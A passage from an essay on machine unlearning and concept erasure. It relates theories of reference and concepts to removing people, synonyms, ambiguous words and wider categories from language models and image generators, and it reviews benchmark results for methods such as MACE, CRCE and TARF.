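The combined method does far less damage than gradient ascent on Wikipedia text, which reached the same zeros by destroying most of what the model knew about other people. The zeros are probably optimistic, since Yamashita and colleagues report the best number of training rounds for each target. A more complete account of the person made the removal more precise. The model's lists of triplets covered only 38 per cent of the facts it had known. When the model was given a list of relations to fill in, coverage rose to 88 per cent and it retained more facts about other people, 89.1 per cent.

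Kripke's objection does not apply directly to this definition. A description theory uses facts to determine whom a name refers to, while Yamashita and colleagues start with the name and collect the facts attached to it. The triplet (Gödel, proved, incompleteness) belongs to the concept of Gödel because it mentions him, even if Schmidt proved it. The method keeps triplets the original model accepts, whether or not they are true. That suits a privacy request, since someone may want a false accusation removed even more than a true fact.

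The objection applies again if Schmidt makes the request, because a set of facts selected by name can miss facts about the person. No triplet in the model mentions him, so this definition leaves nothing to remove, although the model can generate a good deal of text about the man who proved the theorem. If nobody can connect that text with Schmidt, perhaps it does no harm. But if one newspaper reveals the fraud, every reader can make the connection, and the model's account of the proof becomes information about him.

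On Kripke's account, a model could lose every fact about Gödel and still refer to him. If it copied his name into a letter, the name would refer to him because of how people use it, assuming that a language model's words refer to anything. No change to the weights can undo that history of use. In the "triplets only" row, the model lost most of the facts but still produced the name 80.1 per cent of the time. In that test the model was given facts and had to name their subject, so it could still get from the facts to the name, though no longer from the name to the facts. Because it kept that connection, the row is not an example of reference surviving the loss of all the facts.

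The reverse is also possible, and it is worse for privacy. A model that never produced a woman's name could still identify her as the only doctor in a particular village and describe her criminal record. In-context unlearning partly had this effect, since the model gave the target's name much less often but still supplied 80.4 per cent of the facts. But the rate at which it named other people fell nearly as much, so it had mostly become bad at supplying names in general.

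Kripke was right that no set of facts determines whom a name refers to. But a person who asks to be forgotten is concerned with what people can learn about her, and rarely minds that her name still refers to her. Removal should therefore cover every fact about her, under whatever name or description the model stores it, and the links from those facts to her.

### Five theories on one list

The theory-theory and the reference-based accounts draw nearly the same boundary around horses, but they draw different boundaries when people's beliefs are wrong. If a community believes that whales are a kind of fish, its concept of fish includes whales according to the theory-theory, while on Putnam's account the word "fish" never applied to them. On the reference-based view, a removal request can therefore cover things that neither the developer nor the model would classify under the word.

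The table shows how each theory classifies the items on the horse list. The definitions column uses the definition by species, and "reference" covers both Putnam and Fodor, who agree on every item. The classifications apply to the things themselves, not to pictures of them.

| Test item | Definition | Prototype | Exemplars | Causal theory | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steed | goes | goes | goes | goes | goes |
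| mare | goes | goes | goes | goes | goes |
| foal | goes | goes unless the cut-off is strict | goes | goes | goes |
| the animal a jockey rides | goes if a horse | goes if a horse | goes if a horse | goes if a horse | goes if a horse |
| three-legged horse | goes | goes at most cut-offs | goes | goes | goes |
| hairless horse | goes | near the cut-off | goes if the examples include one like it | goes | goes |
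| donkey | stays | near the cut-off | stays if the examples include donkeys | stays | stays |
| seahorse | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| rocking horse | stays | goes if only shape counts | uncertain | stays | stays |

All five theories agree on the steed, the mare, the jockey's mount and the seahorse, and they agree on the foal and the three-legged horse unless someone sets a very strict cut-off. A developer can therefore count a surviving steed as a leak, or a lost seahorse as over-removal, without choosing a theory of concepts. The choice matters for the hairless horse, the donkey and the rocking horse, where classifying by looks and classifying by origins give different answers. Because the theories agree on the mare, a test such as Wang and colleagues', which gives a generator credit for still drawing mares after "horse" has been removed, needs some justification other than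 a theory of concepts.

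## Synonyms, other names and words with several senses

All five theories of concepts would remove steeds along with horses. If a removal left steeds in, a user could get a picture of a horse by typing "steed". *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an erasure method for image generators and requires that an altered generator not draw the erased concept, however the prompt expresses it. It calls this requirement generality.

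### Two names for one thing

The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that two names for one thing can give people different thoughts. "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery in astronomy. Both names refer to Venus, so the object they refer to can't explain the difference. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, a way of presenting the thing, and that a person can understand both names without realizing they refer to the same planet.

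If a concept is the sense of a term, removing "the morning star" from a model could leave all its information about "the evening star" in place, even though both names refer to Venus. Hardly anyone who asks for a removal would accept that result.

Frege's puzzle is therefore a poor reason for limiting a removal to one name, but it shows how a removal could fail. Suppose a model learned about George Orwell's novels from texts that call him Orwell, and about his years as a policeman in Burma from texts that call him Eric Blair. If it never connected the names, any forget set it writes about "George Orwell" will leave out Burma, so the developer has to supply the connection. Facts learned under the same name can also stay unconnected. Saul Kripke imagined a man who hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realize they are the same person.

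With common nouns, someone has to decide which words are synonyms. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine doubted that anyone could define sameness of meaning without circularity. One natural test is whether swapping two expressions ever makes a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, so they pass this test in ordinary descriptive sentences, yet they differ in meaning. Sentences with "necessarily" can distinguish them, since an animal could have had a heart but no kidneys. But Quine argued that understanding "necessarily" here requires already understanding truth by virtue of meaning, and that this notion depends on sameness of meaning.

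H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people largely agree when they apply notions like synonymy to new cases, which would be hard to explain if there were no real distinction. They also denied that a notion needs the kind of definition Quine wanted. Their reply is convincing for "horse" and "steed", but it doesn't give a developer a method for compiling a list of synonyms.

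When a concept is removed from an image generator, the removal should cover every expression that applies to the same things, even if the expressions differ in meaning. Anyone who wants no creatures with hearts in a picture also wants no creatures with kidneys, because they are the same creatures. With a language model, applying to the same things isn't enough, because a developer who removes what the model knows about hearts will usually want to keep what it knows about kidneys.

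### A new format, a new wording or a new name

Research on language models often treats three different changes to a question as the same. The table shows each change, using the fact that Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens, was born in 1835.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| none | When was Mark Twain born? |
| new format | Mark Twain was born in ____. |
| new wording | In which year did Mark Twain come into the world? |
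| new name | When was Samuel Clemens born? |

Testing whether the removal covers a synonym requires a new name, but Ye and colleagues tested new formats. Their benchmark, ORT, asks about 200 well-known people in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question that the model must answer one character at a time. The table shows how much three methods reduced the probability that Llama 3 gave to the right answer, as a percentage of its value before removal.

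| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal tuning | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| negative preference optimization | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |

Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias. Refusal tuning has less effect the more the format differs from the direct questions used in training. The other two methods lower the probability of particular tokens, such as "1947" in a text about Stephen King. In a multiple-choice question, the model can answer "A", a token these methods have not suppressed. Spelling out the answer also avoids the suppressed tokens, because the model then produces shorter ones.

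The multiple-choice column has to be read with guessing in mind. On a question with four options, a model that is only guessing still gives the right letter a probability of about 25 per cent. The original figure was 71.5 per cent, so the largest reduction to expect is 65 per cent rather than 100. Reductions of 6 and 20 per cent are still far short of that. Refusal tuning also had the side effect that Jin and colleagues found. On direct questions that the model should still have answered correctly, it reduced right answers by 48 per cent.

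These results show that a removal can depend heavily on format. They provide no evidence about synonyms, because the questions still use the person's usual name.

### Counting the worst paraphrase

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested whether a model still gives a supposedly forgotten fact when the question is reworded. They wrote 100 questions for a model to forget and 500 for it to keep, on five fairly obscure historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas. Other language models then rephrased each of those 100 questions in 15 ways. Singh and colleagues also asked each version after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages a model to answer rather than refuse. They counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong.

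Compared with asking each question once, this scoring raised the measured knowledge of the altered models by up to 43 per cent. But it also raised that of the original model, Llama 3.2, by 31 per cent, so much of the increase comes from giving a model more chances. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly each time, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in 30 attempts with a probability of

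1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the next. But a worst-case score does measure whether a persistent user could get the fact, which is what matters for a privacy request. It is a poor measure of how much the model still knows unless the original model's score is reported with it.

Removal can hold up when questions are reworded. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" while keeping its predictions on retained questions close to those of the original model. They trained the model on five wordings of each question and tested it on different ones. The worst-case score fell from 76 to 0 per cent, while accuracy on retained questions fell only from 60.1 to 56.0 per cent. On direct questions about ten famous people from RWKU, JensUn reduced the worst-case score from 78.6 to 6.1 per cent,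 and refusal tuning reduced it only to 74.8 per cent.

The wording from which a model learned a fact also affects removal. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people, using either one sentence per fact or three paraphrases. They then removed some of the facts, either by gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model on the target facts and subtracting the resulting change in weights. In 44 of 48 comparisons, facts learned from three paraphrases were as easy to remove as facts learned from one sentence, or easier.

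Training the model on several wordings of each fact brought modest gains. Wu and colleagues scored the trade-off between removing target facts and keeping others. A score of 0.5 means both kinds disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. When they used gradient ascent on the original sentences, Llama 3 scored 0.55 after learning one wording and 0.62 after learning three. Paraphrasing didn't help much when each training text was a short biography that mixed target facts with facts to keep, and most of those scores stayed near 0.5.

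A likely explanation is that a model that learns a fact in several wordings stores it in a form they all share, so removing one wording affects the others. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that, before any removal, Llama 3 gave the right answer in an unfamiliar wording a probability of 0.64 if it had learned three wordings and 0.44 if it had learned one. If names work the same way, a model trained on many phrases like "Samuel Clemens, known as Mark Twain" should lose both names together more easily than a model trained on the names only separately. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues varied the sentences rather than the names.

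### Rank-One Concept Redirection

Nobody can train against every possible format, so Ye and colleagues propose changing something all the formats share. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, makes the model treat the target person as somebody else by changing one matrix in the part of an early layer that adds stored information about a name.

To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, the program runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activations at the name's last token. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it reads, and this average is k. The program also averages the layer's internal state for each name and takes the difference, R. It then changes the matrix so that King's activations produce something closer to Trump's state. From Ye and colleagues' formula for the new matrix, it follows that the output for any activations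 x shifts by

R × (k·Px) / (1 + k·Pk)

P keeps only the parts of an activation that don't occur in a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, which protects ordinary text. The rest of the formula resembles the linear edit in an image generator, since the size of the shift depends on how similar x is to k. The formula has no term for the format of the question or for the person, so another name for King would be redirected only if its activations resembled those of "Stephen King".

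The edit takes 21 seconds. In Llama 3 it reduced the probability of the right answer by 71.5 per cent on direct questions, 59.6 on blanks, 24.5 on multiple choice and 28.7 on answers given one character at a time. These are the best results in all four formats, and retained knowledge lost no more than 7.8 per cent in any format. But the reductions differ greatly between formats, and the model still gave the right multiple-choice letter a probability of 54 per cent. On Mistral, negative preference optimization removed more on blanks but did much more damage to retained knowledge.

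The redirected model also makes false statements. When Ye and colleagues asked it for King's first novel, it named *The Art of the Deal*. When they asked where King's family settled when he was 11, it described him as "later known as Donald Trump" and answered Queens. Redirecting to a famous person worked better than redirecting to an obscure one, so the most effective version attributes a celebrity's life to the target, which someone who asks a company to forget her is unlikely to want. Redirecting the name to random noise avoids this problem but was slightly less effective.

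### Synonyms in image generators

Experiments on image generators have tested other names for the erased object. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time, including airplanes, cats and horses. They then prompted each altered model with the erased word, three synonyms for it and the names of the other nine kinds. The table shows the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

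| Method | Erased word | Its synonyms | Other nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD, remaining layers | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

On average in these tests, removing one word largely removed its synonyms too, but some gaps between a word and its synonyms were large. For automobiles, Unified Concept Editing reduced recognition from 95.8 to 4.7 per cent with the word "automobile", but only from 75.9 to 37.3 per cent with "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar".

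MACE uses no list of synonyms, so it can affect them only through what they share with the target inside the model. It first edits the cross-attention matrices to change how the model handles the other words in the prompt, which also carry information about the target. For "photo of airplane", the edit makes "photo" and "of" produce the output they would have produced in "photo of sky". MACE then trains a small addition to the weights that weakens the link between the target's name and the part of the picture where the target appears.

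Lu and colleagues say that synonyms for objects tend to be "precise and universally acknowledged", but their list includes many words that are not synonyms. For "horse" it includes "steed", "equine" (which also covers donkeys and zebras) and "mount" (which could be a camel or a mountain). For "frog" it includes "amphibian", "anuran" and "tadpole". A model that had forgotten frogs could correctly draw a salamander for "amphibian", so a low score on these words shows that the altered model no longer draws frogs for them, but not whether it still draws the other things they cover.

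Concepts the model should keep also have synonyms. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) tests those synonyms after erasing five kinds of object at once. Unified Concept Editing and ESD both removed the targets' synonyms well but had trouble preserving synonyms of the kept concepts. A retention test that used only the usual words would miss this damage.

### Lists of what to erase and keep

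In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured how close various expressions are to "dog" in CLIP, the kind of text encoder that Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses.

| Text | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|
| pooch | 0.917 |
| cat | 0.912 |
| pig | 0.891 |
| guide dog | 0.855 |
| hound | 0.838 |
| jackal | 0.776 |

No cut-off on this scale separates words for dogs from words for other animals. An edit based on these cosines would affect cats and pigs more than hounds.

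Xue and colleagues asked a language model, ChatGPT-o1, to list 15 expressions to erase along with each target and 15 neighbouring concepts to keep, and to rate its confidence in each. The ratings become weights from 0.2 to 1. For "horse", the list to erase includes "mare" and "stallion" with a weight of 1, "pony" with 0.6, "steed" with 0.4 and "wild horse" with 0.2. The list to keep includes mules, zebras, donkeys and llamas. "Steed" is closer to a synonym for "horse" than "mare" is, but it has less than half the weight. The list to erase also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' test, which counts mares and ponies among the concepts to keep.

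Their method, CRCE, adds two terms to ESD's training objective:

ESD's term + average of w × |edited(v) − anchor(target)|² + average of w × |edited(n) − original(n)|²

Here w is the weight, v is an expression to erase and n is a neighbour to keep. The first new term trains the model's prediction for "steed" toward the same negatively guided prediction used for "horse", and the second keeps the model's response to "mule" unchanged. Each training step uses a random selection of five expressions to erase and three to keep.

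Xue and colleagues held back five entries from each list for testing. The table gives results for 20 kinds of object as the percentage of pictures in which a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about pictures) recognized what the prompt named.

| Method | Target word | Held-back expressions to erase | Held-back neighbours to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| ESD | 3.3 | 39.9 | 69.9 |
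| MACE | 2.1 | 9.1 | 68.8 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 26.3 | 79.6 |

The lists clearly helped to protect neighbours, but they helped less with expressions that were not used in training. CRCE scored 12.8 per cent on the expressions it trained on and 26.3 per cent on the held-back ones, where lower is better. MACE, which had no list, let the concept through less often on the held-back expressions, but it also damaged more neighbours. CRCE's 26.3 per cent is probably optimistic, because it is the best of 16 results, which ranged up to 55.8 per cent depending on how many expressions and neighbours were used at each step.

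The test of other names is weak for celebrities. The expressions for Tom Cruise include "charismatic screen presence", which describes many actors. Even before removal, the generator drew the right celebrity for only 17.9 per cent of the held-back expressions, so a fall to 1.3 per cent is little evidence of removal. Using such broad expressions for removal can also damage related concepts. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, their list included "Gotham City antagonist", and the altered model could no longer draw Batman.

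The two studies disagree about Unified Concept Editing. Lu and colleagues found that the classifier still recognized 98.5 per cent of the other objects after this edit, while Xue and colleagues reported a rate of only 14.6 per cent for neighbours. Closer neighbours are harder to keep, but Lu and colleagues' ten kinds of object also included close pairs, such as cats and dogs. Different settings probably account for part of the gap, so it would be unwise to compare methods across the two papers.

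Synonym lists are also useful in models that recognize pictures. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents each picture's embedding as a weighted sum of concepts. It sets the weights of the target and its synonyms to zero and trains the model to preserve what remains, such as the grass around an animal. As in CRCE, the result depends on compiling the right list.

### One word with several senses

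"Crane" can mean a long-legged bird or a machine that lifts loads. The two concepts have different extensions, so a developer who is asked to make a model "forget cranes" has to find out which one to remove. When a word's senses are related, as with "chicken" for the bird and the meat, what to remove depends on the purpose of the removal. Someone who wants no chickens in pictures because the birds frighten her may not mind a roast chicken, but a vegetarian might.

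A word's embedding can combine several senses, so it doesn't determine which one is removed. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Arora and colleagues found that, in models that give each word one fixed embedding, an ambiguous word's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of embeddings for its senses. Suppose the embedding of "crane" is 0.8 times a bird direction plus 0.6 times a machine direction, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. The smallest linear edit that fully changes "crane" then changes the bird direction 80 per cent as much as it changes "crane", and the machine direction 60 per cent as much. If the retain set contains the machine direction, the edit leaves that direction unchanged and changes the bird direction 125 per cent as much as "crane". At least in this simplified case, a developer can therefore choose which sense to remove by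 putting the other in the retain set.

In a real generator, the text encoder adjusts a word's embedding to its context, so the embedding of "crane" in "a crane lifting steel" should be closer to the machine sense. But context doesn't always make the sense clear. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) addresses what it calls homonym duplication in image generators, and uses a language model to determine which sense a word has. Ambiguity also affects any forget set made of the generator's own images. If the generator draws birds for some prompts with "crane" and machines for others, training on these images targets both.

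People's names raise the same problem when they share a word. Lu and colleagues want to erase the actor Paul Walker without affecting the actor Paul Wesley. They argue that the early steps of generating a portrait produce a vague outline that could be anyone, and that the later steps determine whose face it is. Their method, MACE, therefore concentrates its training on the later steps. When they erased 100 celebrities at once, a face detector still recognized 84.6 per cent of the pictures of 100 others, against 61.8 per cent when training covered all steps equally. In their example pictures, Bill Murray remained recognizable after they erased Bill Clinton. The 84.6 per cent is an average over all the retained celebrities, so it doesn't show whether those who share a name with a target were recognized less often.

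This remedy may not work as well for "crane", because a bird and a machine look different from the early steps on, while two men called Paul have similar outlines. By the later steps the picture already shows either the bird or the machine, and training that weakens the word's effect at those steps could damage pictures of either.

Xue and colleagues treat "bat (animal)" and "bat (sports equipment)" as different targets, and they instructed the language model to write separate lists for each meaning of an ambiguous word. But the 15 neighbours to keep when removing the animal include owls, moths, dragons and fairies, and no baseball bat, so their test would not detect a model that had lost both kinds of bat.

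No published experiment appears to remove one sense of a word and report a separate score for the other. Dai and colleagues' safeguard, which stops "baseball bat" from counting as a mammal, deals with the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could ask for "a crane wading in a marsh", "a crane on a building site" and "a crane" before and after erasing "crane" using pictures of birds, and count the birds and machines in each set of results.

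## Narrower and wider categories

"Steed" and "horse" apply to the same things, but "vehicle" applies to every car and also to other things, such as bicycles. On the classical theory, removing "vehicle" therefore removes cars too, while removing "car" still lets the model draw any other vehicle when someone asks for one.

### Kinds, modifiers and stages

One word or phrase can be narrower than another in different ways. "Corgi" names a kind of dog, and a corgi remains a corgi all its life. "Red car" adds a modifier to "car", and a red car can be repainted blue. "Foal" names a young horse and "mare" an adult female, so the same animal can be first a foal and then a mare.

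In all these cases, removing the wider concept should remove the narrower one, but the difficulty of removing only the narrower one varies. A generator that has lost "corgi" can draw other breeds when someone asks for a dog. One that has lost "red car" must still draw red buses and blue cars, so it has to keep both "red" and "car" and lose only the combination. One that has lost "foal" should still draw grown horses, although every grown horse was once a foal. The distinction between stages of life matters most with people. A woman who was famous as a child might want a model to stop producing pictures of her at that age but not mind pictures of her as an adult.

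A modifier doesn't always make a concept narrower. A wooden table is a table, but a wooden horse is a toy or a statue, and most people would say that a toy car isn't a car.

The relation "is a kind of" holds in only one direction, whereas similarity is symmetric. In the smallest linear edit, every other word receives a share of the change equal to its cosine with the target. If "vehicle" and "car" have a cosine of 0.7, erasing either word gives the other 70 per cent of the change. A correct edit would change "car" fully when the target is "vehicle", but barely change "vehicle" when the target is "car". No rule that uses only the cosine between the two words can do both, so the developer needs another source of information about which category contains the other.

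### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

Saha and colleagues built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark to test their rule that removing a concept should also remove everything beneath it in a tree of concepts. They took 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and grouped them under 11 wider headings such as "vehicle" and "food". They added modifiers for size, colour and material, with three values each. Since a prompt can also leave a modifier out, each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056.

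The study tested six methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4: Unified Concept Editing, ESD, MACE, and three others from 2024, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn. Each altered model drew four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures then judged whether the target appeared.

When the target was a single object, such as "cup", the set to erase contained the word and 63 modified versions of it. CLIP found the target in 92.7 per cent of the pictures before erasure and in 23 to 34 per cent afterwards, depending on the method. Erasure worked better than average on the bare word. For "cup" alone, CLIP's detection rate fell below 10 per cent with all four methods that Saha and colleagues report. In one of their examples, every method stopped the generator from drawing a bird for "a bird" but not for "a red bird". Some of these failures are debatable, because the rule also counts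 a rubber elephant as an elephant.

Erasing the word for a wider category hardly affected the narrower categories within it. The table shows how often CLIP still detected the wider category when the prompt named one of its members, with or without modifiers.

| Erased heading | Before erasure (%) | After erasure, lowest to highest of six methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| animal | 92.6 | 89.7–94.8 |
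| food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| furniture | 97.0 | 89.4–97.0 |
| appliance | 91.0 | 87.8–91.0 |
| outdoor | 91.0 | 88.9–93.3 |
| sports | 88.3 | 81.0–84.8 |
| electronic | 86.0 | 78.6–81.2 |
| accessory | 91.7 | 75.4–81.6 |
| kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

Saha and colleagues say in their introduction that members of six categories evaded erasure in more than 80 per cent of cases, but in their results they give the number of categories as eight. With CLIP as the judge, seven categories stay above 80 per cent for all six methods. With one of the other judges, the figure for "sports" after MACE is 78.9 per cent, so only six categories, the first six rows of the table, stay above 80 per cent with every judge.

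Comparing the scores with those of the unaltered model is more informative than checking them against the 80 per cent line. In eight of the 11 categories, no method lowered the score by eight points or more. A generator with "vehicle" erased by any of these methods would still draw cars and bicycles almost exactly as often as before.

Several of the headings aren't really wider categories. Forks are listed under "kitchen" and scissors under "indoor", but neither is a kind of the thing named. Nobody who asked a model to forget kitchens would expect it to lose forks, so it isn't a failure if forks survive. Oddly, scores fell furthest for "kitchen" and "indoor". The generator may have still drawn the fork but no longer put a kitchen around it, and the judges were looking for a kitchen. The evidence that kinds survive is therefore best for vehicles, animals, food, furniture and appliances, where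 the members mostly are kinds of the thing erased.

In SEE, erasing an object's name removed most of its modified versions on average, while erasing "vehicle" removed almost no vehicles. This is probably because "red cup" contains the word "cup", so the altered response to that word affects the whole phrase, but "car" does not contain the word "vehicle". People also tend to caption a photograph of a car with "car", so a generator has few chances to learn the two words together. Even so, erasing a word doesn't always remove the phrases that contain it. "Car" was one of the three hardest objects to erase. Across its 64 prompts, CLIP still found cars in 34.5 per cent of pictures after Unified Concept Editing, 61.4 after MACE, 68.1 after RECE and 81.3 after SPM. SEE doesn't include life stages or sexes, so it can't show whether "foal" behaves more like "red cup" or more like "corgi".

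### Damage to other objects and stray modifiers

SEE also measures the effect of erasure on concepts outside the set to erase. CLIP recognized the right object in 92.2 per cent of pictures of these concepts before erasure and in 53 to 67 per cent afterwards. The damage was worse for things close to the target. After "cup" was erased, recognition of wine glasses fell from 91.2 per cent to between 41 and 47 per cent. The damage also spread to objects that shared a modifier with the target. After "blue couch" was erased, a model could no longer draw a blue chair.

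These losses are much larger than those Lu and colleagues measured. After MACE, their altered generators still drew the other nine kinds of object 97.4 per cent of the time, whereas SEE's figure for MACE is 55.5 per cent. SEE's prompts are more complicated, but the unaltered generator handled them well, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

Saha and colleagues use the term "attribute leakage" for cases where a modifier of the erased object moves to something else in the picture. Their prompts named two objects and gave only the erased one a modifier, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". In the unaltered model, the modifier also appeared on the other object in 35.0 per cent of pictures. After erasure, this rose to between 52.1 and 61.1 per cent. They report that size leaks most. Size does have the highest rates after erasure, but its rate was already 55.3 per cent before. Colour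 rose more than size with all four methods for which they give the breakdown, from 20.4 per cent to between 45.5 and 50.1 per cent.

A user who wrote "blue couch" wanted blue only on the couch, so removing the couch should remove the blue too. But the prompt still contains "blue", and these methods were trained or calculated to change the response to "couch". To remove a noun cleanly, a method must also remove the words that modify it in that sentence, and no list of target words can specify those in advance.

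Saha and colleagues also tried erasing an object together with all its modified versions. When they erased everything at once, the generator continued to draw couches. Erasing the items one after another worked better, although RECE and MACE still left couch-like objects. The researchers compared the two procedures only by how well each removed the target. Since a single erasure already damaged many other objects, 64 erasures in a row might do far more harm.

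### When the examples are narrower than the target

Sometimes the examples a developer receives are narrower than what the person requesting removal wants removed. Zhu, Han and colleagues study this problem in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (posted in 2024, published in 2026). They work mainly with image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. Their main data set, CIFAR-100, has 100 narrow labels sorted into 20 groups of five. The group "people" consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women, so its labels divide one kind of thing by age and sex.

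In their main example, the forget set always contained the pictures of boys and girls. They varied the target of the removal request, and whether they had trained the classifier to give narrow labels such as "boy" or wide ones such as "people". For comparison, they trained another classifier from scratch without any pictures of the target. The table shows the percentage of target pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly. Fine-tuning here means further training on everything outside the forget set, in the hope that the model forgets what is in it.

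| Case | Labels the model gives | Target | Trained without the target | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all matched | narrow | boys and girls | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| target mismatch | narrow | people | 0.0 | 58.2 | 21.4 |
| model mismatch | wide | boys and girls | 88.2 | 92.7 | 6.8 |
| data mismatch | wide | people | 0.0 | 82.6 | 6.0 |

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent both work when everything matches. In the target-mismatch case, fine-tuning removed only what was on the list. Babies, men and women make up three fifths of the people, so at 96 per cent accuracy, the model's score on everything it kept in the matched case, they would contribute about 58 percentage points to accuracy on people as a whole. Gradient ascent also affected classes that were not on the list. If it again reduced accuracy on boys and girls to about 1 per cent, the model must still have recognized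 roughly a third of the babies, men and women.

The model-mismatch row shows that successful removal can leave a high score. A classifier that has never seen a boy or a girl still labels 88.2 per cent of them "people", because it learned about people from babies, men and women. Gradient ascent reduced that figure to 6.8 per cent, so by this standard it removed far too much. It probably removed babies, men and women as well. Overall accuracy on the pictures to keep was 3.8 points lower than in the retrained classifier, and misclassifying every remaining baby, man and woman would lower it by about three points.

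The significance of this row depends on whether the removal is for privacy or safety. Someone who wants her photographs out of the training data has no complaint if the model can still recognize that she is a person. But if the purpose is to prevent an image generator from drawing children, making it match a model trained without images of children isn't enough, because such a model might still infer what a child looks like from images of adults and babies.

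### Representation gravity

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by what they call representation gravity, the tendency of examples near the forget set to be forgotten with it. "Near" refers to distance in the classifier's internal numbers, measured from the centre of the forget set. To find out how strongly an example is affected, they compare the model's loss on it before and after some gradient ascent:

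|loss before − loss after|

A classifier that only has to label both boys and men as "people" doesn't need to separate them, so it represents them similarly, and removing boys also removes men. Zhu and colleagues describe the two as closely entangled. If the classifier has to tell boys from men, it represents them separately, and removing boys is more likely to leave men intact. The same forget set can therefore remove more from one model than from another, depending on the categories each has learned. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where forgetting spreads between texts whose gradients point in the same direction.

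Zhu and colleagues use the effect to find the rest of the target. Their method, TARF, starts with gradient ascent on the reported pictures and checks which other labels lose accuracy fastest. It treats those labels as part of the target and drops them from the retain set. It then continues the gradient ascent with decreasing strength while training on the remaining pictures, and finishes by training on them alone. In the data-mismatch case, this reduced accuracy on people to zero, and test accuracy was 79.0 per cent, against 80.2 for the retrained classifier. In a harder version of target mismatch, where the target covered seven narrow labels and the forget set only two, TARF again reduced accuracy on the target to zero, while gradient ascent alone left it at 38.0 per cent.

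In the target-mismatch case, TARF has to be told how many more labels belong to the target, a large hint that nobody supplies with a real request. Pictures of boys and girls fit "people", but they also fit "children", which would add babies and leave out men and women. Similarity can rank the candidates, but it can't determine where the person who made the request would stop.

### Building a hierarchy before erasing

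In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange concepts in a hierarchy before erasing them. They start from the problem that erasing narrow concepts can damage the wider category. As they erased 10, 30 and then 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, the generator became visibly worse at drawing "a person". Although the celebrities had different faces, the training suppressed some features that every person shares.

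Tu and colleagues' method sorts the targets into groups and assigns each group a wider word to protect. For a group containing macaws, jays and bald eagles, that word is "bird". The method then adds a product of two small matrices, AB, to each weight matrix it edits. B acts on a text embedding first, so if B maps the embedding to zero, the edit has no effect on that embedding. Tu and colleagues choose B so that its directions are at right angles to the main directions in the embeddings of bird descriptions. They freeze B and train only A to remove macaws and the other birds in the group. The response to "bird" should then hardly change, however training alters A.

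This supplies the direction that similarity lacks. If a developer erases "car" in the earlier example and retains "vehicle", the share of the edit that "vehicle" receives drops from 70 per cent to zero. Suppose "bus" has a cosine of 0.75 with "car" and 0.7 with "vehicle", and "minivan" has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7. The share for "bus" then falls from 75 to 51 per cent, while the share for "minivan" falls only from 90 to 80. Protecting "vehicle" therefore also partly protects other kinds of vehicle, but kinds of car still receive most of the edit.

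Experiments support this. Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four words for sexual content at once. After erasure with their method, a classifier recognized 4.2 per cent of the erased objects and 65.0 per cent of the objects meant to be kept. With MACE, the figures were 9.2 and 50.6 per cent. The classifier had recognized 97.4 per cent of the objects before erasure, so even the better method lost about a third of what it should have kept.

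The hierarchy contributed little to that improvement. Without the grouping, recognition of erased concepts was 6.0 per cent instead of 5.8, and recognition of kept ones was 72.5 instead of 72.9. Grouping mainly reduced storage, from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes. The protected directions made more difference, as replacing them with an ordinary trainable matrix reduced recognition of kept concepts to 67.8 per cent.

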